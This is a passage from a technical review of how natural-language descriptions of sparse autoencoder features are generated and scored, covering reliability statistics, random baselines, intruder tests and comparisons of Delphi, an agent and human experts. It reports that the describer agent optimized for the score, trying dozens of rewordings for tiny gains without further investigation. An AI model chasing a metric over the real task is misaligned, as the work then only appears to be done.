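Fuzzing did worst overall, and the researchers advise against using it as the only measure. Their fuzzing scores averaged only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, while the runs stored on Neuronpedia averaged 0.84. If nearly all features score close to chance, their ranking must be mostly noise. The result is therefore good evidence against this implementation of fuzzing, but weaker evidence against more successful ones.

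Averaging over several samples would help in some cases. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average over $n$ samples is

$$\frac{n \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (n-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

It takes 14 samples to reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, at the detection ICC of 0.18. If the true ICC is zero, no number of samples is enough.

The effect of changing the text is harder to judge, because a feature may behave differently in different material. One Pythia feature was described as responding to bacterial species in web text and to computer viruses in code. Both descriptions scored well on simulation (0.87 and 0.79), perhaps because the feature responds to infection in general, but either one alone would give a reader much too narrow an idea of it. Differences in material can't fully explain the unstable scores, however, because scores also varied between the two collections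 of general web text.

Published comparisons of SAE designs often rely on average scores from one sample of one corpus. In this study, the choice of design accounted for at most 15% of the variation in any score, and usually much less. On Pythia, a standard ReLU SAE had a higher average simulation score than a Matryoshka SAE (0.76 against 0.60), but on Apertus the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly higher (0.68 against 0.64). The researchers recommend repeating the test on several samples and reporting at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the overlap between the top-ranked features. They tested only one scorer and one layer per model, so other setups may be more or less stable.

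### Features of models that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. Some were Pythia models before any training, and others were trained models whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they took a trained model and gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then described and scored 100 features from each SAE.

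Fuzzing scores were about the same for the trained and random versions of the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, and the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The control helps explain why random models can score so well. A random network still turns the same token into a similar vector each time, so many features fire on a single token, as in Anthropic's shuffled one-layer model. One feature of the untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on "Fest", as in "Comic Fest", and another on "trainers". These features are monosemantic by the usual definition, since each responds to one thing, but they don't reflect anything the model learned.

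Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the two kinds of model. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 for one that divides its activation equally among eight. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if features there stand for more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens (high entropy) and that a description still predicted well (high scores). Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, and that the average score does not show this difference.

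### Features with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, but froze either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at its random starting values. In a milder version, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

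Researchers scored 200 features from each SAE on 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. The soft-frozen SAE had an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. The researchers conclude that a high score does not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The conclusion seems right, but calling the soft-frozen SAE "random" understates how much it can learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can change these directions a great deal. More importantly, the encoder was free to learn, and it determines when a feature fires, which is all a detection test measures.

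The frozen encoder tests this point better. Each of its features fires when the activation vector points far enough along a random direction, and training sets only the threshold and the decoder. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7. That is far below the fully trained SAE's average, so training does affect the score, but 30% is still surprisingly high for random directions. Similar passages have similar activation vectors, so a strict threshold on a random direction can pick out a group of related passages, and random counterexamples make that group easy to recognize.

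In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well with the wrong features, at least when the true features occur independently, as they did here.

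A high description score is still evidence that a feature's activating passages have something in common, but without a comparison to a random baseline, it isn't evidence that the language model learned the concept or uses it as a unit. The baselines don't show that trained features aren't monosemantic, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a judgment about SAEs.

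### Features that account for most of the activation

Average scores also give every feature the same weight, even though a few features do much of the work. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

An evaluation of more than 600 SAEs found that, in the typical SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input. In some SAEs, they supplied over 30%.

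Zhang and Wang object to validation sets that contain no activating example. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. If it contains neither, a scorer that predicts no activation anywhere is right every time, so the description "Socrates" gets perfect accuracy, and so does an unrelated description such as "bananas". Features that fire on almost every token have the opposite problem. A random sample contains no tokens on which they are inactive, so it can't reveal false positives.

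The usual detection and fuzzing tests include activating passages by design, which avoids the worst of this problem. The tests could still miss half of the feature's meaning if all those passages happened to mention Socrates.

Zhang and Wang's own test sorts inputs into low, medium and high activation for each feature. The scorer sees one example from each group, without the values, and uses the description to rank the three. Guessing gets the full order right one time in six. To check the test, they took 80 artificial features and compared the correct description of each with one that swapped the high and medium cases. Their test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. Predicting binned values did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring for at most 22. This shows that yes-or-no tests can miss errors about how strongly a feature fires.

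They then divided the features of each SAE into quarters by average dominance. The scorer found the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. A dictionary's average would fall by less than two percentage points even if only the most dominant quarter counted. The gap was larger, at 5 to 6 points, for TopK SAEs and the related BatchTopK design, and was not significant for JumpReLU or Gated SAEs.

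Dominant features still scored lower both when Zhang and Wang matched features by firing frequency and when they separately allowed longer descriptions, so frequent firing and difficulty of summarizing don't seem to fully explain the gap. The gap also appeared in artificial data with known concepts, where no language model judged the features and the dominant ones were less likely to fire within a single concept. At least part of the problem therefore seems to lie in the features rather than their descriptions.

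Delisle and Tan (2026) suggest a possible reason in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In many language models, a few huge values make most of the variation in the activation vectors lie along one direction, and a TopK SAE can build that direction from many different combinations of features. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and found that, on average, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's output had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Features that mainly combine to build one big direction would be hard to describe individually. But importance to the output is different from dominance, and nobody has tested whether these are the features that Zhang and Wang found hard to describe. One could rerun the ordering test on SAEs trained by Delisle and Tan's method, which removes the big direction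 first.

### Counterexamples from similar features

Random passages make weak counterexamples, so one remedy is to use passages on which a similar feature fires and the feature in question doesn't. The description in the first worked example fits 80% of the firing tokens and 2,200 of the 999,000 silent ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 90% when the silent tokens are random. If a similar feature fired on half of the silent tokens, and the description fitted all of those, balanced accuracy would drop to 65%.

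Zhang and Wang describe two features in Pythia-160M that would suit such a test, one that fires on "the" and one that fires on possessives such as "their" and "whose". Their decoder directions are similar (cosine 0.74), and turning on either feature made the same next token more likely. They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. A description such as "words that introduce a noun" would fit both, but testing it on possessives would show that it is too broad for the first feature.

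Decoder similarity seems to be a reasonable way to find such neighbors, since Zhang and Wang found that features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.42). But it is only a first filter, because in about 15% of the pairs with similar directions, one feature fired mostly where the other did, so most of its passages can't serve as counterexamples for the other.

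The score no longer measures how often the description fails on ordinary text, unless the researchers weight each group of counterexamples by how common it is. Absorption can also make a good description look bad. For example, the word "short" would be a natural counterexample for the "starts with S" feature, which does not fire on it because a similar feature fires instead. The test would count this as an error in the description, although the feature is at fault.

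Korznikov and colleagues used random counterexamples, so their comparison is worth repeating with harder ones. If scores then fell to chance for the features with frozen encoders but not for the trained ones, the description score would be much more convincing. Paulo and Belrose used somewhat harder counterexamples in their odd-one-out test, where the intruder comes from a passage that activates another feature, though not necessarily a similar one.

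### Finding the intruder

That test also needs no descriptions, which is a further advantage because even descriptions by human experts can score badly. Paulo and Belrose tried it on 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and served as the judges themselves. When the four activating passages came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations, they identified the non-activating passage 78% of the time. Their overall accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Guessing would give 20%.

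Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with that of the human judges. Two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 with each other on a smaller set of 40 features, so Claude was nearly as good a substitute as another person. The choice of judge still matters, since Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. A method that needs less compute, which replaced the judge with a small network that measures how similar passages are, did little better than chance and had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human results. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it gave too little weight to the token on which the feature fired.

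The intruder test needs no explainer, but its scores still depend on which passages are sampled. Nobody has yet published an ICC for those scores across new samples.

Intruder detection also isn't a strict test of monosemanticity. Suppose a feature fires equally often, and equally strongly, on Socrates and on Los Angeles. Four random activating passages have a 1 in 8 chance of all being about the same subject and a 3 in 8 chance of splitting evenly. In both cases the intruder is the only passage whose subject no other passage shares. Half the time the split is three to one, so there are two such passages and the judge has to guess between them. A perfect judge would therefore be right 75% of the time, more often than the human judges were on the average feature. Showing more passages at once would make it clear that the feature fires on two subjects.

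The intruder test also does not separate trained models from untrained ones. If four passages each had "Fest" marked, the intruder would be easy to find even if the feature came from an untrained model. Intruder test results therefore need the same comparison with an untrained model as description scores do.

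## Fifty Gemma features described by a pipeline, an agent and human experts

Intruder tests don't use descriptions, and in detection tests a language model judges them. Parkhamchuk and Payne began by reading the descriptions themselves. Their project was part of the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring program for AI alignment research. They took the first 50 features of a 16,000-feature SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 described each feature using Delphi, the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline, and a person wrote another description for comparison.

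By the researchers' standards, a description should cover most of the feature's activations, stay accurate for edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the model's output, and be one or two short sentences long. Nineteen of Delphi's 50 descriptions failed at least one of these criteria.

| Failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that left out a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
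| No mention of the effect on the output | 7 | An account of the text that activates a feature, when the feature anticipates a word related to applications |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and times, when 14 words about times in formal event announcements were enough |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |

The failure rate is 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 52%, but it depends heavily on the criteria. Only nine descriptions (18%) were too broad, too narrow or wrong about what activates the feature. The other ten failures were hard to read or left out what the feature does to the output, and could still have been right about when the feature activates.

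Parkhamchuk and Payne count descriptions that are too broad or too narrow as failures of "sensitivity". Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in only a small minority of interpretable features, but Parkhamchuk and Payne cite them as finding it in most.

### Features that affect the next word

Delphi shows the explainer the passages that activate a feature, but not the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The explainer is therefore unlikely to detect that a feature mainly raises the probability that the model will write a certain kind of word.

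*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a description should cover both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. For example, one feature fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

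They gave GPT-4o mini three kinds of evidence for writing descriptions. The first was the usual set of activating passages. The second was the list of tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes, which takes a single matrix multiplication to compute. For the third, they held the feature at a high value on 32 short prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

They then tested each description from both sides. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random features. A language model had to pick the text that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. These are the pass rates for SAE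 features from the main activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B:

| Evidence for the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Tokens that the direction favors | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Tokens whose scores changed | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three | 66.6% | 64.9% |

Descriptions from activating passages failed the input test for 43% of features, although the test is easy. A description passes if at least one of its five sentences activates the feature and the other five sentences do not. Adding evidence about the output raised the pass rate by 10 percentage points for the same features, so the descriptions must have caused some of the failures.

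The share of features that are about the output depends on the definition. Parkhamchuk and Payne put it at about 15%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions of 100 features and found no clear relation in 13% of cases, a close match in 41%, and something in between in the rest. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the input and output sides differed in meaning for 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions of both.

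Parkhamchuk and Payne say that all automated methods give wrong explanations of output features, but "incomplete" would be fairer. Delphi's description of the feature that anticipates words about applications scored 85.5% on detection, so it was a decent guide to when the feature fires, though it would be little help to someone who wanted to steer Gemma with it.

### Adding tools and human experts

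To fix these failures, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent, again using Claude Haiku 4.5. It could look at activations of different strengths, see which tokens a feature promotes, steer Gemma, and save observations. Its most useful tool let it write new sentences and check whether they activated the feature. For example, one feature seemed to respond to "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, but these did not activate the feature, so it concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

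The agent corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responded to nouns related to television. Describing each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70, so describing the whole SAE would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000.

Researchers with interpretability experience also wrote descriptions, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. The table shows average scores for the 27 features that have scores for all three descriptions. The embedding test uses a small network to turn text into vectors and measures whether a description is closer to passages that activate the feature than to other passages.

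| Describer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

(The summary of the study compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages over all three tests.)

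Delphi and the agent each won 13 features, so the 2.2-point gap between them means little. The experts' low scores are unlikely to be due to chance, even with this small sample. If each describer were equally likely to win any feature, the experts would win at most one of 27 only about once in 4,000 such studies.

The fuzzing column deserves the least weight. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen built fuzzing items the way Delphi now does by default and found that every silent passage had a mark at the same position. A rule that checked only this position was right 97.8% of the time. Detection uses no marks, so it doesn't have this problem.

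The agent struggled partly because it optimized its descriptions for the score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then tried 45 rewordings for a gain of 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, because knowing a feature's effect on the output doesn't help a scorer predict when it fires. As the researchers improved its instructions, its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both the agent and Delphi.

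### A short description against a fuller one

One feature responds to "so far". Delphi described it as "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human description, which added that the feature also fires on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

A scorer that applied both descriptions correctly could not produce this gap. If the test has equal numbers of activating and silent passages, the share of activating passages the scorer missed and the share of silent passages it wrongly accepted add up to 5% for Delphi's score of 97.5% and 82% for the human score of 59%. Any passage that contains "so far" fits both descriptions, so the human description can't miss more activating passages than Delphi's. The difference would have to come from false alarms, which means at least 77% of the silent passages would have to contain "thus far" or "to date", phrases that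 are rare in ordinary text.

Claude Haiku most likely misapplied the longer description. This case is therefore evidence of a problem with the scorer rather than the feature, which seems unusually clean. Even a perfect scorer could have given the human description only 2.5 points more than Delphi's, so getting the rarer cases right adds almost nothing to a description's score on this test.

Another human description, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, did well when the researchers tested it by hand but scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. Claude must have accepted non-activating passages more often than activating ones, so it seems to have misread the description rather than been unsure about it.

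The scorer had a different difficulty with the feature that anticipates words about applications. The human description identified this anticipation and scored 55%. To use the description, Claude would have had to work out where Gemma expects such a word, which is not always where one appears. The description may therefore be true but of little use in a detection test.

The embedding scores also suggest that the scorer contributed to the experts' low detection scores. The experts trailed Delphi by 27 points on detection but by only 1.6 on the embedding test, which doesn't need a language model to interpret the description. This evidence is only suggestive, because the embedding test may be too coarse to tell good descriptions from mediocre ones.

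### Qualifications for the weak activations

Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the low human scores to a trade-off. A feature's strongest activations often look clean, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. A person who investigates carefully adds qualifications to cover these, which makes the description more accurate but harder for a scorer to use as a rule for sorting passages.

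This may well happen, but if the test samples activations in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary text, the weaker ones can't be as different as the explanation suggests. Suppose Delphi's descriptions fitted only the top 2% of activations and never caused a false alarm. The scorer would find 2% of the activating passages, for a detection score of 51%. The actual score was 85%, which requires finding at least 70% of them. Either the test contained a far larger share of strong activations than ordinary text does, or Delphi's short descriptions also fitted many weaker ones. Separate scores for each range of activation strength would show which explanation is right.

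The blog post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* reports worse results. Its author had a language model describe 40 features of Gemma 3 27B from each feature's five strongest examples, then tested the descriptions on the next ten using Delphi. Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. One feature's top three examples mentioned Redbubble, a print-on-demand site, but the seventh was a note about a software fix and the eighth was about an Indian forest bandit. This suggests that descriptions can start to fail well within the strongest activations. However, the dictionary was much wider, with 262,000 features, and each description was based on only five examples. The author also suspects that something may be wrong with the tests.

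### Does each feature have a score ceiling?

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that each feature has a highest achievable score and that the describers are already close to it. They grouped the 27 features by token concentration, the share of a feature's activations that fall on its most common token. The "best" column averages the highest score that any of the three describers achieved on each feature.

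| Token concentration | Features | Best | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

The best score falls by about 15 points from the most concentrated features to the least concentrated. Features that fire on many different tokens are probably harder to describe, but the size of the drop is uncertain because most groups have only five features.

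"Ceiling" is too strong a word for the best of three attempts. The researchers write that all three methods converge near this ceiling for difficult features, but the human experts were 17 points below it in the bottom row. The other two methods did converge, but they used the same language model, and the agent had learned to write like Delphi. Their scores correlated at 0.81 across features, which would also happen if some features have easier test passages.

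The experts were furthest behind Delphi on the most concentrated features, by 19.5 points. This also contradicts the researchers' claim that the gap between describers grows as features become less concentrated. If flawed features were the reason for low human scores, the gap should be smallest on the most concentrated features, because a feature that fires mostly on one token is the easiest to describe.

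Parkhamchuk and Payne call their results weak evidence that the quality of the SAE's features is the limiting factor, and mention splitting, absorption and polysemanticity as possible causes. The difference between the rows of the table supports this somewhat. The low human scores barely support it, because in the clearest cases the scorer made a mistake.

### Bad descriptions of good features

The full title of FADE, the evaluation method of Puri and colleagues, ends with "Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features", which is nearly the opposite diagnosis. The method uses four measures so that different faults leave different patterns:

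- *Clarity* tests whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts from it, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these with its activations on random text.
- *Responsiveness* tests whether the feature reacts to the concept in real text. A language model rates passages from across the activation range. After dropping those in which the concept is only partly present, the researchers compare activations where it is clearly present with those where it is absent.
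- *Purity* uses the same ratings to test whether strong activations occur only with the concept.
- *Faithfulness* tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal $|2q-1|$, where $q$ is the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random text without it. A value of 0 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. If ties count as half and the feature is silent on nearly all random text, clarity is roughly the share of the newly written texts that activate the feature. (The published formula counts ties as losses, which would give a perfect score to a feature that never fires, so the software presumably handles them differently.)

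Purity is average precision. The researchers rank the passages by activation strength. At each passage that contains the concept, they calculate what share of the passages up to that point contain it, and then they average these shares. If only the passages ranked 1, 2 and 4 contain the concept, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, so purity is 0.92.

For faithfulness, let $R_0$ be the share of the model's continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any other setting. The score is

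$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1-R_0}$$

or zero if this is negative. A rise from 2% to 20% would score 0.18.

Puri and colleagues applied these measures to 1,000 random features from each of two Gemma SAEs. One had the same layer and width as the SAE in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study. They compared the descriptions on Neuronpedia with new ones they generated from sentences that strongly activated the features.

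| Descriptions | Features in the SAE | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| New | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| New | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The new descriptions did better on the same SAE, so the improvement must come from their wording. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used FADE to refine their prompts. Other changes to the explainer also raised clarity. On the smaller SAE, clarity was 0.39 with descriptions by Llama 3.2 1B and 0.61 with descriptions by GPT-4o. Showing the explainer 50 sentences instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

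Many SAE features had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Puri and colleagues think the descriptions of these features are close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce activating text, as when a feature for "under someone's belt" is described as "belt". That example is convincing because a better description exists. For other features, absorption could cause the same pattern. New texts about the concept would then often fail to activate the feature, however good the description.

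FADE also detects faults in features. One feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its clarity and purity. Making the description "each" more precise would not help, and a description that listed all the other words would be long.

### Other agents, other diagnoses

Features may not set a firm limit on scores, since better describers have raised them. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents which experiment and revise made predictions 7.7% more accurate than existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. One of these features turned out to respond to parallels between concepts. The paper concludes that such features may be understandable, but not from a single attempt at describing them.

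Liu and colleagues tested their agent on 100 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their input score avoids the problem with "so far" because no language model has to predict whether a passage activates the feature. Instead, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes prompts that fit the description and closely related prompts that do not, and the researchers run both through Gemma. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and the share of related prompts that don't. The agent's first descriptions scored 82.1% and its revised descriptions scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for the agent in *SAGE* (2025).

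This is good evidence that most of these features have a concise description that fits their stronger activations. It is weaker evidence about their weak activations, because the researchers treat activations below a threshold as inactive and compute a new threshold for each description. The agent also revised its descriptions using the same kind of score that the researchers report.

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) compared an original description of each feature with up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they seem.

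When the original description still scored best, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that the feature was usually poorly defined or polysemantic, and all the descriptions did about equally well. One such feature seemed to fit "coding snippets and equations" about as well as "terms related to medical research and methodologies". This supports Parkhamchuk and Payne's suspicion for some features. By contrast, another feature was first described as relating to knowledge about technology but turned out to respond to informal French, which every revised description mentioned.

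Parkhamchuk and Payne's 27 features are well suited to separating the causes, since each already has three descriptions. A stronger language model and a few people could repeat the detection test on the same passages. If the human descriptions then scored as well as Delphi's, the original scorer had caused the gap. Running Gemma on new sentences written from each description would show which descriptions are too broad, without using a scorer. For the first feature, a hundred sentences containing "thus far" and "to date" would be enough to show whether the longer description is right.

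## Pattern languages, tested revisions and trained describers

The fuller description of the "so far" feature scored badly because a language model misapplied it. Writing the description as a pattern that a program can match, like the formulas for Arabic and DNA in the one-layer model, avoids this kind of error. Researchers at OpenAI generated such patterns automatically in 2024. Most later methods have returned at least partly to ordinary words and tried to choose them better. A better description might cover more of a feature's activations, cause fewer false alarms, or both, and the methods differ in which of these they measure.

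### Token patterns with wildcards

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, worried that descriptions in English often have high recall but low precision. The feature for "stop" after "don't", which EleutherAI used as an example in its 2024 post, comes from their work. Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the scorer was too expensive, so they adapted an older method that describes a feature as a collection of short token sequences:

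1. Take up to 16 random passages that activate the feature. Shorten each one from the front for as long as its last token still activates the feature.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a padding token. If the feature still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which matches any token.
3. Use the patterns to predict where the feature fires in other text. Another 16 activations serve to measure recall.

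Suppose one of the passages ends in "please don't stop". GPT-2 splits "don't" into two tokens, "don" and "'t". If the feature still fires on "'t stop" alone, the pattern also matches "won't stop" and "can't stop", but not every use of "stop".

In SAEs for GPT-2, the patterns generally fitted best when the dictionary was large and few features were active at once. One exception was an SAE with only 2,048 features, with 512 active on each token. Its average feature fires on a quarter of all tokens, so a pattern that matched everything would have a precision of 25%.

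Matching a pattern takes very little compute, so researchers can count its false alarms on ordinary text, where the feature appears at its natural frequency. Patterns are weaker on recall, because a wildcard stands for any token and can't be limited to a category such as colors. If a feature fires equally often on 100 different words, 16 examples will contain about 15 of them, and patterns made from those examples will miss about 85% of the activations.

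### Patterns with categories of meaning

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, tried to keep the structure of such patterns while adding categories of meaning. One feature of GPT-2 fires on variants of "expected to", and they describe it as follows:

`[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`

A symbol matches an exact string, in this case "to". A lexeme matches every form of a word, so this one includes "expects" and "expecting". The third building block, a field, matches words related in meaning, so `[:field expect:]` might include "anticipate", which would be too broad here. Two blocks side by side must match in that order, a vertical bar between them matches either one, and a question mark makes a block optional. A pattern can also require a context, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

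GPT-4o mini wrote and scored descriptions of 100 features from every layer of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. The plain-language descriptions came from two existing methods, one that shows the explainer five examples with a number next to each token and one that shows it 20 examples with the activating tokens marked. These are the average scores for Gemma SAEs with 16,000 features, using three of FADE's measures alongside detection and fuzzing:

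| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language, 5 examples | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Plain language, 20 examples | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Semantic regex, 10 examples | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Semantic regexes do about as well as the better plain-language method on clarity, but they trail it by 6 to 19 points on the other four measures, and with this many features chance can't explain gaps of that size. Boggust and colleagues nevertheless conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. They liken clarity to precision and the other four measures to recall, which would mean that semantic regexes cause about as many false alarms as good plain descriptions and miss more of the activations. Semantic regexes have much higher clarity than the weaker plain-language method,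 but the pattern language probably isn't the reason, because their prompt was adapted from the better method's.

GPT-4o mini had to learn the pattern language from a short explanation, and it sometimes misread the building blocks. When the stronger GPT-4o did both the writing and the scoring for 520 GPT-2 features, the gap to the better plain-language method shrank only slightly, from 5 to 4 points on detection and from 13 to 12 on purity. The explainer also had only half as many examples when it wrote semantic regexes, which may account for some of the difference.

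Semantic regexes are more repeatable than plain-language descriptions. Given different samples of a feature's activating text, the explainer produced an identical semantic regex 33.6% of the time, while the two plain-language methods produced identical descriptions 12.2% and 0% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from length, because the better plain-language method writes descriptions with a median of 139 characters, against 41 for semantic regexes, and two long sentences can mean the same thing without matching exactly.

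The researchers also tested how well people understand the two formats by asking 24 AI experts to read descriptions of GPT-2 features. For each feature, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Participants did at least as well with the semantic regex as with the other format on 9 of 12 features. If the formats were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time without ties, and more often with them.

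The plain description of the "expected to" feature added that the phrase indicates anticipation. This led one participant to offer a sentence about "the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. In other cases, the description was too brief. Given only `[:field days of the week:]`, many people wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly because the feature responds more to days within full sentences.

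For all 12 features, the descriptions in both formats scored above 75% on detection, and the researchers had judged them accurate. The study therefore compares how well people use accurate descriptions in each format, but does not measure how often descriptions in either format are accurate.

### Searching for passages that refute a description

Another approach keeps descriptions in ordinary words but looks harder for evidence against them. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore that a feature may have several meanings. They search for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. If a description also fits these sentences, it is too broad, and the explainer has to revise it.

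Such a search could have helped with the Dart feature in *SAEExplainer*. A sentence about putting a button inside an HTML template fits the feature's old description, web development, but doesn't activate the feature. Including this sentence in the explainer's input would have provided evidence that the description should be narrower.

Ma and colleagues combine the search with two changes to how descriptions are written. They split each description into separate components, which makes it easier to list several meanings, and the explainer works through a tree of revisions instead of stopping at its first attempt. They report that both changes improved the descriptions, and that the similar sentences exposed biases in existing methods that weaker tests had missed.

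In principle, the method's counterexamples mainly remove false alarms, and its additional components can cover activations that a single phrase misses. But when a feature does not activate on a close counterexample because of absorption, adding an exception to the description only records a flaw in the SAE.

Counterexamples can also refute a description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a 2026 follow-up, examines features that seem to represent reasoning. It reports that some variants of strongly activating reasoning passages suppress the feature, and that steering with such features had little effect on the benchmarks tested. The paper concludes that SAEs can favor simple cues that often accompany reasoning. If a feature responds to a phrase typical of reasoning, for instance, naming that phrase would describe the feature better than any refinement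 of "reasoning".

### Training a describer on measured activations

Searching for counterexamples takes work for every feature. *SAEExplainer*, published in June 2026, moves this work into training. Its describer is a version of the model under study, and it reads a feature's decoder direction instead of example passages. The researchers add this direction to the describer's own activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to the same length:

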